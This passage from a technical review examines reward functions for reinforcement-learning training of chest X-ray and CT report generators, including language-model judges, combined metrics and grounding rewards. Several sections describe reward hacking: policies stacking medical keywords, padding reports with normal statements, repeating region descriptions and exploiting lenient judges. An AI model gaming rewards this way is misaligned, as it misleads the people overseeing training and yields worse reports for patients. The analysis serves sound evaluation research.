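The adjustable balance covers only the 14 labels, and a missed pneumothorax counts the same as a missed enlarged heart. Fluency depends on a text-overlap term with a weight of 0.1, and the team also deleted repeated sentences and those shorter than three words from the output before scoring it. In one published example, the radiologist had described emphysema, but the model wrote that the lungs were hyperinflated and, in the next sentence, that they were clear.

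## Rewards from language-model judges and from combined metrics

Disease labels don't record the size or side of an effusion, and entity matching penalises correct paraphrases. A language model that reads the generated and reference reports in full can in principle avoid both problems. Developers now use such models as judges to reward and evaluate report generators. The main alternative is to combine several simpler metrics into one score, and some systems use both approaches.

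### How a judge counts errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare a generated report with the reference report. The judge does not see the image. Its prompt asks for the number of errors in six categories, with separate counts for errors that are clinically significant and those that are not:

- reporting a finding that the reference does not contain
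- missing a finding that the reference contains
- putting a finding in the wrong place
- getting a finding's severity wrong
- mentioning a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- leaving out a comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

The judge also lists the findings on which the two reports agree. A program then extracts the counts and computes

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E},$$

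where $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E$ the number of clinically significant errors. The score is 0 if nothing matches, and insignificant errors don't affect it.

The judge was trained on GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Some pairs were two reports matched at random, some included output from a report generator, and others contained deliberate changes to a finding's presence, size, severity or location. In one published example, the location of infiltrates in the right lung was changed from "upper middle" to "upper dorsal". GPT-4 counted one significant error and three matched findings, two of which were normal statements, so the score would be 0.75. It missed a second change, from "faint" to "subpleural" infiltrates.

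The table applies the formula to the effusion reports, assuming a judge that reads them correctly and counts each mistake once.

| Treatment of the effusion | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A: "No pleural effusion" | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Report B: correct, in other words | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Small left pleural effusion" | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| No mention | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

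GREEN is the first reward covered so far that scores Report B above every wrong report, including the one with the effusion on the wrong side. But it treats the three mistakes as equally bad. A missed pneumothorax that needs immediate treatment would count as one error, the same as a missed small effusion, if the judge classified both as significant.

The formula also determines how probable a doubtful finding must be for mentioning it to raise the expected score. If the report currently scores $G$ and the reference would not mention the finding if it were absent, the threshold is $G/(1+G)$. At a score of 0.33, roughly what RadVLM-GRPO reached on MIMIC-CXR, the threshold is 25%. It rises to 50% for findings that radiologists routinely report as absent, because correctly stating the absence then counts as a match. This credit also lets a model raise its score by padding reports with normal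 statements, an exploit covered later.

CheXprompt uses the same six categories but needs no specially trained model. Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, gave GPT-4 the two reports along with five fixed examples, each with average error counts for every category. CheXprompt counts errors and gives no credit for correct findings, so a report with one error and ten correct findings gets the same count as one with one error and one correct finding. GREEN would give these reports 0.91 and 0.5.

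### How well judges agree with radiologists

Both teams tested their judges on ReXVal, a collection of 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted errors in the same categories. Agreement here means Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the radiologists' total error counts, Ostmeier and colleagues give these values:

| Score | Kendall's tau |
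|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN | 0.63 |
| Number of errors counted by GREEN's model | 0.79 |

GREEN's lead over RadCliQ is well within the margin of error. The plain error count does much better than the GREEN score, which is unsurprising because the target is also an error count. CheXprompt's count also exceeded 0.75, and it differed from the average of five radiologists by 0.55 errors per report, while the sixth radiologist differed by 0.71. GPT-4 was therefore about as accurate as a single radiologist at counting errors in these 200 pairs.

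GRPO needs a judge that can tell which of several reports on the same image is better. In a small test by Ostmeier and colleagues, two radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays, each with two reports by the same model, and chose the report they preferred. When the radiologists agreed, GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%), a range that just includes the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was higher when the radiologists were more confident, which suggests that GREEN is better at separating clearly good reports from clearly bad ones than at separating reports of similar quality, which make up most of a group late in training.

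### What a judge costs

Scoring a report with GREEN takes 3.75 seconds on one data-centre GPU, or about 1.06 seconds in batches of four. ROUGE takes 0.015 seconds, and GPT-4 can take up to 22 seconds. RadVLM-GRPO's run produced about 1.2 million reports. Scoring them all with GREEN at the batched rate would take one GPU about 15 days, and adding GPUs would shorten the time but not lower the total cost. ROUGE would take five hours.

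The judge's verdict also depends on the prompt. When Ostmeier and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly which of two reports was better, it agreed with the radiologists only 23% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when GPT-4 counted errors and matches under GREEN's instructions and the formula turned the counts into a score. The direct prompt allowed GPT-4 to call the reports equal, which may account for part of the gap. GREEN's prompt is not entirely consistent. It limits the judge to findings that appear in both reports, but two of its six categories concern findings that appear in only one.

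Error counts can also change with the language model used as judge, even under similar instructions. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, overcounted errors and agreed with radiologists much less than GPT-4 did. Counts can also be far off when a judge is used on a type of scan it wasn't trained on. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, the GREEN judge trained only on chest X-rays was off by 5.3 significant errors per report, when the average report had 9.2. Further training on reports from other kinds of scan reduced the difference to 3.1.

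These averages describe errors on a fixed set of reports. As with label extractors, a policy can learn to use phrasings that the judge misreads, so an error that is rare in that set can become common during training.

### RadCliQ and the case for combining metrics

The main reason to expect a combined reward to resist exploitation is that its metrics may have different blind spots. If they do, a trick that raises one score should leave the others unchanged or lower them. RadCliQ is the most widely used combination, and RadVLM-GRPO used it as a training reward.

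RadCliQ's developers started with 50 reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each one, they searched the training set for the report that scored highest on BLEU, then repeated the search with BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, which compares the two reports' disease labels as vectors. This produced the 200 pairs that became ReXVal. Six radiologists counted the errors in each retrieved report, and a linear regression then predicted the total count from the metrics. The first version used only two of them:

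$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

Each $z$ is a metric's score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This version explained 42% of the variation in the radiologists' counts.

The current version, RadCliQ-v1, combines four metrics, with weights of 0.377 for RadGraph F1, 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for CheXbert similarity and 0 for BLEU. BLEU, the text-overlap metric, added nothing to the regression beyond the other three, so it does not affect the score.

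Suppose a reward applies these weights to the raw scores in the effusion example. Report B, the correct one, matches the reference's disease labels and Report A does not, which puts B ahead by 0.253. Report A leads on RadGraph entities by 0.71 to 0.38, which is worth 0.12. The false report therefore wins if its BERTScore is more than 0.35 higher than B's, which is quite possible because nearly all of A's words appear in the reference. With the complete variant of RadGraph F1, A is ahead before BERTScore is counted. The two components that depend most on wording miss some of the same errors and carry three-quarters of the weight, so the disease-label component cannot always offset them.

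A weighted sum also lets a policy make up for a loss on one component with a gain on another. With equal weights, a rise of 0.10 in BERTScore cancels a fall of 0.10 in RadGraph F1. If matching the reference's style is easier than finding more abnormalities, most of the policy's improvement can come from style, and it is impossible to tell this from the total alone.

Another weakness of the fitted weights is that they describe how the metrics relate to errors in 200 Impressions that radiologists wrote for other patients, chosen because they already scored well. A policy's reports differ from these, often including Findings, and they change during training. The developers saw signs of this problem when they scored reports from real generators. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked every generator above a baseline that picked a report at random. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, which together carry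 62% of RadCliQ's weight, did not, even though BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists on the 200 pairs.

### UniRG's two-step reward

UniRG, which Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in January 2026, combines RadCliQ's components with a language-model judge. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, also RadVLM's starting point, on four public datasets. They then trained it with GRPO, using a two-step reward and sampling 16 reports per image.

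In the first step, which lasted one pass through the data, the reward was the weighted sum of RadCliQ's components:

$$R_1 = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}$$

The second step started from the best model of the first and ran for another pass. It added a term for the number of errors, $n$, that CheXprompt counted:

$$R_2 = R_1 + \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

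The first step used no KL penalty, and the second used one with a weight of 0.03 to keep the policy close to the model that had already learned to score well on RadCliQ. Introducing the judge late also means it scores fewer reports, although one pass over some 560,000 studies with 16 samples each still produces about nine million.

The error term has the most influence on reports that are nearly right. Removing a report's only error adds 0.25 to the reward, while going from six errors to five adds 0.012. When every sample for a difficult image contains many errors, the RadCliQ components therefore determine most of the ranking. This may be sensible if judges count small numbers of errors more reliably, but it weakens the clinical signal for the patients whose reports are worst.

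Liu and colleagues tested the design by training the same SFT model on MIMIC-CXR with different rewards. The combined reward gave more balanced gains than single-metric rewards, and the best RadCliQ score. A BLEU-only reward did clearly worse on RadCliQ throughout training. The RadCliQ comparison is biased towards the combined reward, because that reward's weights came from RadCliQ.

A separate experiment compared the two training stages. The RadCliQ column shows the inverse, so higher is better in every column.

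| Training on MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| SFT | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Without SFT, the policy scored higher than the supervised model on two components but well below it on RadGraph F1. Its total was almost as good, because a weighted sum allows gains on some components to offset a shortfall on another. Liu and colleagues suggest that RadGraph F1 depends on specific phrasing, which a model learns more directly by imitation. After SFT, all three components rose and, once weighted, contributed nearly equal shares of the gain. So the combined reward did not push this policy towards one easy component, at least when it started from a model that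 already wrote in the radiologists' style.

The most informative ablation removed CheXprompt from the reward. Without it, the number of clinical errors per report fluctuated during training and showed no consistent improvement. With it, the number fell steadily. CheXprompt counted the errors in both runs, so the fall shows only that a policy can learn to score well on the metric used to reward it. The lack of improvement without CheXprompt is harder to dismiss, because that policy was not rewarded for lowering CheXprompt's count. Its reward came from RadCliQ, a formula fitted to predict radiologists' error counts, yet optimising RadCliQ did not reduce the errors counted by CheXprompt, which is a good substitute for those radiologists. Either RadCliQ stopped tracking errors once it was optimised, or SFT had already achieved most of the improvement that RadCliQ can measure.

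The same caution applies to comparing UniRG with MedVersa and MedGemma, two earlier medical models, because CheXprompt was used to train UniRG but not the other two. CheXprompt found at most one error in 21.3% of UniRG's reports, 16.1% of MedVersa's and 3.1% of MedGemma's. It found four or more errors in 14.8%, 32.3% and 43.5%, respectively.

UniRG also led on RaTEScore, a metric that compares medical entities, allows for synonyms and negation, and was not part of the reward. This makes it unlikely that the gains are purely an artefact of the training metrics. The evidence is limited, though, because RaTEScore compares entities with the same reference report, much as RadGraph F1 does, and because the other systems in the comparison also differ from UniRG in their data and base models.

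### HiMed-RL's shifting weights

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, also combined overlap metrics with a judge, but they changed the balance gradually. Their framework, HiMed-RL, has three levels:

- The token level is BLEU-4.
- The concept level adds ROUGE-L to METEOR, a text-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, and includes a bonus for medical keywords.
- The semantic level is a judge, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gives the report up to one point each for accuracy, relevance and completeness.

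A format score of +1 or −1 joins the first two levels to make the low-level reward. At training step $t$, the total is

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\,R_{\text{low}} + (1-\alpha(t))\,R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \alpha(t) = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{10{,}000},\ 0.1\right).$$

The judge's score has a weight of 0% at the start, 50% at step 5,000 and 90% from step 9,000 on. This schedule is meant to teach the model the form and vocabulary of a report before the judge assesses its diagnosis.

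The keyword bonus is easy to exploit because it rewards every listed term in the generated report, whether or not the reference contains it, and rewards "no pneumothorax" as much as "pneumothorax". A cap limits the total but doesn't discourage a policy from collecting the full bonus on every image. Wang and colleagues publish a report from early in training that contains both "diffuse interstitial opacities" and "lungs are clear", along with a diagnosis of pneumonia and heart failure that the reference contradicts. They call this reward hacking and say the model stacked medical terms to raise its score. A later report, generated after the judge was given more weight, was coherent and correct. Their explanation is plausible, but one example cannot rule out that the early model was simply undertrained.

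Most of the ablations are hard to interpret because the team scored them with ROUGE-L, which is part of the reward. On MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L was 0.101 with the judge alone, 0.258 with the two overlap levels together, and 0.271 with all three. A model trained only with a judge that ignores wording would probably score low on ROUGE-L even if its reports were good. RaTEScore is better evidence because it was not part of the reward. It was 0.544 with the shifting weights and 0.525 with fixed, equal weights. Shifting the weights gradually therefore helped slightly, but both runs included the judge, so the comparison does not show what the judge added.

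### When the judge is the weak point

None of these studies measured how often a policy earned reward through a judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) measured this for written answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

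The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. During evaluation, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's score therefore came from the judge rather than the criteria.

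To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited medical criteria. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

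Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. All three have counterparts in radiology. "Small right pleural effusion" is a criterion with three parts, and a lenient judge might accept an effusion of the wrong size. It might also infer a normal heart from "no acute abnormality", or accept "opacity" where the reference has "consolidation".

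HiMed-RL's choice of judge looks risky. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel on medical answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 83%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that HiMed-RL used, agreed on only 62%. It wrongly credited 37% of criteria and wrongly rejected 1%, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the policy. These figures may not carry over to HiMed-RL, because comparing a report with a reference is a different task and the settings may have differed. But a judge with this bias would give a policy many ways to earn undeserved reward.

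UniRG's falling error count could also reflect exploitation of its judge, and only a different judge or a radiologist could determine whether it does. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how much the policy's answer probabilities changed when they added the rubric to its prompt. The size of this change closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and stopped shrinking at about the time the policy stopped improving. Nobody has yet tried this measurement on radiology reports.

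Problems remained even with a better judge. The team compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the model it had started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel's members are also language models.

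HiMed-RL's keyword bonus is lopsided in the same way as these rubrics. GREEN and CheXprompt are less so, because both count false findings as errors. But none of their six error categories covers length or readability, so even a perfect judge using them would not penalize a report that buried its one important finding among many correct but trivial ones.

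## Rewards that check location, reasoning and consistency

Text-based rewards compare one text with another, so a report can score well for the wrong reason. A policy that cannot detect an effusion can still guess that one is present whenever the heart looks large, and a correct guess earns the same advantage as a real observation.

*Beyond Language Optimization* offers evidence that GRPO with text-based rewards mainly changes the writing. The team trained Qwen3-VL on MIMIC-CXR with SFT and then GRPO, and swapped the vision encoders of the SFT and GRPO models. The swap hardly changed either model's CheXbert F1 or RadGraph F1, and freezing the encoder during GRPO also made almost no difference. In a sample of 178 disease instances, GRPO corrected 44 predictions and made 20 correct ones wrong. For over 70% of the corrected predictions, maps of the image areas that influenced the report looked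 much the same before and after GRPO. The language model may have learned to make better use of the same visual features, which is a real improvement but cannot recover a finding that the encoder fails to capture.

### Scoring a box

The usual measure of location is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size scores 0.6 if it is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, and 0.33 if it is shifted by half.

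Gundersen and colleagues used IoU as a reward for a task called visual grounding. The prompt names an anatomical region, an abnormality or a phrase from a report, and the model answers with boxes. An algorithm pairs predicted boxes with reference boxes one to one, and each pair counts as a partial match in proportion to its IoU. With $n$ predicted and $m$ reference boxes, the natural formula for this "soft F1" is

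$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{IoU}}{n + m}.$$

A single box with an IoU of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and adding a stray second box cuts the reward to 0.4. The evaluation metric, mean average precision (mAP), counts a box as correct only if its IoU exceeds 0.5. Used as a reward, that cut-off would score an IoU of 0.49 the same as a complete miss, whereas soft F1 gives credit for every improvement.

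| Model | Anatomy | Abnormalities | Phrases, MS-CXR | Phrases, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL with GRPO | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| RadVLM (SFT only) | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM with GRPO | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |

The figures are mAP in percent. The general-purpose model improved greatly, and RadVLM, which had already learned from boxes during SFT, gained between 1.7 and 4.0 points. A model cannot earn this reward with stock phrases, so the gains are better evidence that it uses the image than a text score would be. The anatomy results are the least convincing, because organs lie in much the same place in every chest X-ray and a model could do well by learning their average positions. Abnormalities are harder to locate, but the prompt names the abnormality, so the task does not test whether the model would notice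 it unprompted.

The team ran GRPO separately for boxes and for reports, so the experiment does not test whether learning to place boxes improves reports. The reward also needs a reference box for every target, which ordinary reports do not provide.

### Checking the reasoning region by region

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, describes a model that lists anatomical regions before writing the report, each with a bounding box and a short description of its contents. The reference boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to 38 anatomical regions. The team taught the model this format with 13,000 examples and then ran GRPO on 74,000.

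An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, the spatial reward is the average IoU over all reference regions, with 0 for any region the model leaves out. The description of a region earns its RadGraph F1 only if the box is roughly right:

$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25]\,R_{\text{factual}}$$

This gate is lenient, since a box of the right size can be off by almost 60% of its width and still pass. Raising it to 0.5 lowered the reports' RadGraph F1 from 23.7 to 20.2. The team attributes the drop to too few descriptions earning any reward early in training.

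The published formula covers only the reasoning, although the team also rewarded the final report. Rewarding the report alone gave a RadGraph F1 of 21.0, rewarding the reasoning alone gave 23.2, and rewarding both gave 27.9. With only the reasoning rewarded, the model tended to report left and right effusions in separate sentences where a radiologist would write "bilateral".

A smaller experiment, with a quarter of the training data, separated the two parts of the reasoning reward:

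| Reasoning reward | RadGraph F1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 21.2 | 28.9 | 55.2 |
| Boxes only | 20.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Descriptions only | 20.3 | 26.9 | 54.3 |
| Both, with the gate | 23.7 | 32.3 | 55.3 |

Using either part of the reward alone did slightly worse than using neither. With boxes only, the model located the regions correctly but repeated the same description in several of them, which the team calls reward hacking. With descriptions only, the reward also credited findings attached to the wrong region. This second result is weaker evidence because its scores match those for a gate of 0 on all five published metrics, though a gate of 0 should still include the box reward. One of the two sets of scores may be mislabelled.

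This evidence consists entirely of text scores, and RadGraph F1 was part of the reward. The average IoU rose during training, but the boxes surround normal anatomical regions rather than abnormalities. A policy can outline the right lung perfectly and still produce a description that doesn't depend on what the image shows there. A more direct test would be to mask the image inside a box and see whether the description changes.

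### Looking again at doubtful regions

Radiologists often look again at areas they are unsure about. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this habit into a 3-billion-parameter model. When its reasoning contains a hedge such as "may" or "appears", the model can output a box, pointers to the image patches inside it, and a sentence about what the region shows. The model learned this from about 101,000 images with boxes around regions that radiologists had described with hedges, and from 1,909 worked examples of reasoning.

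The reward for these revisits needs no reference boxes. BiomedCLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match medical images with text, measures the similarity $s$ between the contents of box $b_e$ and the sentence $t_e$ that follows it. Almost any piece of a chest X-ray somewhat resembles almost any sentence about one, so the reward subtracts $\bar{s}_e$, the average similarity for random boxes of the same size. Averaged over $E$ revisits, it is

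$$r = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big[s(b_e, t_e) - \bar{s}_e\big].$$

The policy chooses both the box and the sentence, so it could earn this reward by boxing something distinctive, such as the heart, and describing it in general terms. The reward measures whether the sentence suits the region, so a wrong diagnosis can also score well. In one case published as a success, the boxes closely matched the reference boxes, but the reasoning described a mass on the left side and raised concern about lung cancer. Neither the radiologist's report nor the model's own final report mentions a mass.

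Removing the revisit reward from the GRPO stage lowered CheXbert macro F1 from 14.0 to 13.0 and recall from 32.4 to 30.6. It also raised precision from 18.0 to 26.1, so the reward made the model's positive findings less reliable. ROUGE-L fell from 32.7 to 16.1, perhaps partly because the model without the reward wrote longer texts. These F1 values are not comparable with those in other papers. Chen and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 6.3 for the earlier model MAIRA-2, while Gundersen and colleagues measured 35.8.

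The team also tested whether the model revisited the images that needed a second look, which made up 35.0% of the test set. Before GRPO, it revisited 25.5% of all images and caught 25.6% of those that needed it, no better than chance. After GRPO, it revisited 51.6% and caught 64.3%. Most of that increase comes from revisiting more often, since random revisits at the new rate would have caught 51.6%. By these figures, about 44% of the revisits after GRPO were needed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that precision and box overlap remain limited.

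The revisit reward may also encourage hedging, because hedging makes a revisit possible. Radiologists wrote "appears" 2.0 times per thousand words, and the model wrote it 4.3 times before GRPO. The model's rate rose to 6.7 after GRPO without the revisit reward and to 8.1 with it. GPT-4o rated the reasoning in 50 reports from each of these three versions of the model, and their average scores were almost the same.

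### Training the vision encoder directly

*Beyond Language Optimization* uses a supervised method to change the model's visual features. The researchers took a model already trained with GRPO and trained a copy of its vision encoder on 38,552 questions about whether a given region showed one of four abnormalities. They inserted the copy's features for a region into the original model and kept the cases in which this made the correct answer more likely. They then trained a small adapter to reproduce those features and leave those of other regions unchanged.

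With MedGemma as the base model, CheXbert micro F1 rose from 60.4 to 63.0 and macro F1 from 33.3 to 36.3. The selection step mattered, since transferring the features without it (and with a simpler adapter) lowered micro F1 to 56.5. The GRPO model never correctly identified consolidation, a dense filling of the air spaces, and F1 for this finding rose from 0 to 37.2.

The team also tested recognition region by region. On randomly chosen cases, F1 rose by 3.6 to 5.7 points for each of the four abnormalities. Gains were larger on difficult cases, but the team defined these partly by the original model's mistakes, so almost any change to the model would have improved scores there. The random sample is the best evidence among these experiments that visual recognition improved, although its labels come from report text rather than a new reading of the images.

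### Agreement between findings and diagnosis

A report can also contradict itself, for example by describing clear lungs and then diagnosing pneumonia. A reward can detect this without bounding boxes, using only a labeller applied to both parts of the report.

In *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat the Findings section as the model's reasoning and have the model finish with a machine-readable list of the 14 CheXbert labels. Their consistency reward compares this list with the labels that CheXbert extracts from the narrative. Each label scores 2 points if both mark it positive, 1 if both mark it negative, and −0.3 if they disagree. The reward is the average of the 14 scores.

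Suppose the patient has an effusion. The consistency reward is 1.07 if the narrative and the list both report only the effusion. It is also 1.07 if both call the X-ray normal, because "No Finding" is then the one positive label. Claiming all 13 labels other than "No Finding" in both places would earn 1.93. A report can therefore be consistent and wrong, and this formula gives a higher reward to consistent over-reporting.

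Other terms in the reward limit the damage. Consistency has a weight of 0.2 in the total, while agreement with the reference labels has a weight of 0.5 for the narrative and 1.0 for the list. BERTScore and a format check make up the rest. Leaving aside BERTScore and uncertain labels, naming a disease in both the narrative and the list raises the expected reward if the disease's probability is above 32%. Without the consistency term, the threshold would be 36%.

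| Training | Narrative macro F1 | List macro F1 | Self-consistency | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.4 | 35.7 | 89.1 | 0.627 |
| All five rewards | 37.0 | 37.4 | 92.2 | 0.631 |
| Without consistency | 27.1 | 27.4 | 75.7 | 0.509 |
| List accuracy and format only | 34.8 | 34.1 | 89.5 | 0.602 |
| Without narrative accuracy and BERTScore | 35.0 | 35.0 | 92.1 | 0.554 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the third row that the consistency reward is essential. But the run with only the list accuracy and format rewards also lacked it, and its self-consistency stayed at 89.5. The collapse may therefore have come from an unstable run or a conflict between the remaining rewards. The last row shows the loophole, since its reports were as consistent as the full system's but less accurate and further from the radiologists' text.

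The full system beat SFT by only 0.6 points on the narrative. CheXbert supplied the training labels, the reward and the evaluation. The system's narratives also became much shorter than the radiologists', which the team calls "length collapse". None of these measurements tests whether the system uses the image.

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) applies a similar check to the Findings and Impression sections. Its consistency reward is 1 if every disease label in the Impression also appears in the Findings, and 0 otherwise. The reward uses neither the image nor the reference report. An Impression can leave out the most important finding and still pass, and one with no positive labels always passes. The rule can also penalize good reporting. If the Findings describe an opacity and the Impression interprets it as pneumonia, CheXbert assigns two different labels and the report scores 0.

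A second reward compares the Impression with the reference. It adds a disease's weight if the model names the disease correctly and subtracts that weight if the model misses it or reports it falsely. Dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax have larger weights. A base reward covers language and medical entities. The F1 in this table is for the Impression on MIMIC-CXR.

| Training | Consistency | CheXbert F1 |
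|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.747 | 0.332 |
| GRPO with base reward | 0.772 | 0.368 |
| Base and consistency | 0.789 | 0.368 |
| Base and Impression | 0.821 | 0.359 |
| All three | 0.851 | 0.394 |

Adding the consistency reward after the others raised consistency by 0.030 and F1 by 0.035. Adding it to the base reward alone left F1 unchanged. The Impression reward improved consistency more than the consistency reward did, probably because accurate Impressions and accurate Findings tend to agree. The rise in F1 shows that the complete system improved in more than internal consistency, but F1 still measures only a match between texts. Du and colleagues do not report how often radiologists' own reports pass the consistency test, so it is unclear whether a score of 1 would be desirable.

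### Abnormality sets in CT

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, also have their model end each report with a list of abnormalities. The model reads a three-dimensional section of a CT scan, either chest or abdomen. The region determines which findings the list may contain (30 for the chest, 29 for the abdomen) and which headings the report must have. The reward does not check where in the scan a finding lies. It is

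$$R = 2F_1 + 0.5\,S + L,$$

where $F_1$ compares the model's list with the reference list, $S$ scores the headings and layout from 0 to 1, and $L$ is a penalty of up to 1 for reports shorter than 180 tokens or longer than 900. A list that combines "no finding" with an abnormality earns no $F_1$ reward.

The reference lists come from existing reports, which a language model mapped to a vocabulary developed with radiologists. A finding that a report did not mention counted as absent only if the scan covered the whole region. This avoids penalising the report-generation model for reporting a finding in an organ that the radiologist had no reason to discuss.

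Training used no KL penalty, so the layout and length terms had to help keep the reports readable. The team also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group, which gave tiny differences between nearly identical reports less influence than in standard GRPO.

$F_1$ is calculated only from the list, so a correct list attached to well-formatted boilerplate would earn the maximum reward of 2.5, even if the text contradicted the list. On the CT-RATE dataset, the final model had a macro F1 of 0.610 when asked only for a list of abnormalities, and 0.592 when evaluators took the labels from its reports. The small gap suggests that text and list mostly agree, though similar averages can hide contradictions in individual reports. A consistency term like that of Zhao and colleagues would penalise such contradictions. Both scores were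 measured after SFT and GRPO together, so they do not show how much the reward contributed or whether it improved the model's reading of the scan.

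## Experiments that change the reward, and the exploits they exposed

Most of the exploits described so far follow from the reward formulas, and a policy may never find them during training. Experiments that change the reward and keep most of the set-up fixed give better evidence. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 did this, with conflicting results on which rewards are safe. In two of them, a text-overlap reward improved clinical scores more than a reward built on clinical entities.

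### Four rewards, one starting model

Gundersen and colleagues ran GRPO from the same SFT model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR test reports, with average length in characters.

| Reward | Length | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | BERTScore | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 207 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 53.3 | 1.14 |
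| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 59.2 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 61.6 | 0.93 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 59.2 | 0.92 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 48.8 | 1.20 |

The first three rewards improved every metric. GLEU's gains are surprising because it only counts shared word sequences. It raised micro F1 by 7 points, while RadCliQ, whose formula includes a comparison of CheXbert labels, raised it by 8. GLEU also did better than RadCliQ on macro F1, which should have fallen if the policy had learned to deny every doubtful finding, as GLEU's formula encourages. Word overlap should track clinical content best when a model has already learned the radiologists' phrasing, and RadVLM had done so in a large supervised stage.

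Gundersen and colleagues warn that longer reports may partly explain why the models trained with GLEU and BERTScore rewards had higher GREEN scores. Length could explain their lead over the RadCliQ-trained model, whose reports were about 35 characters shorter, but not their gain over the SFT model, whose reports were just as long.

### Why RadGraph F1 produced short reports

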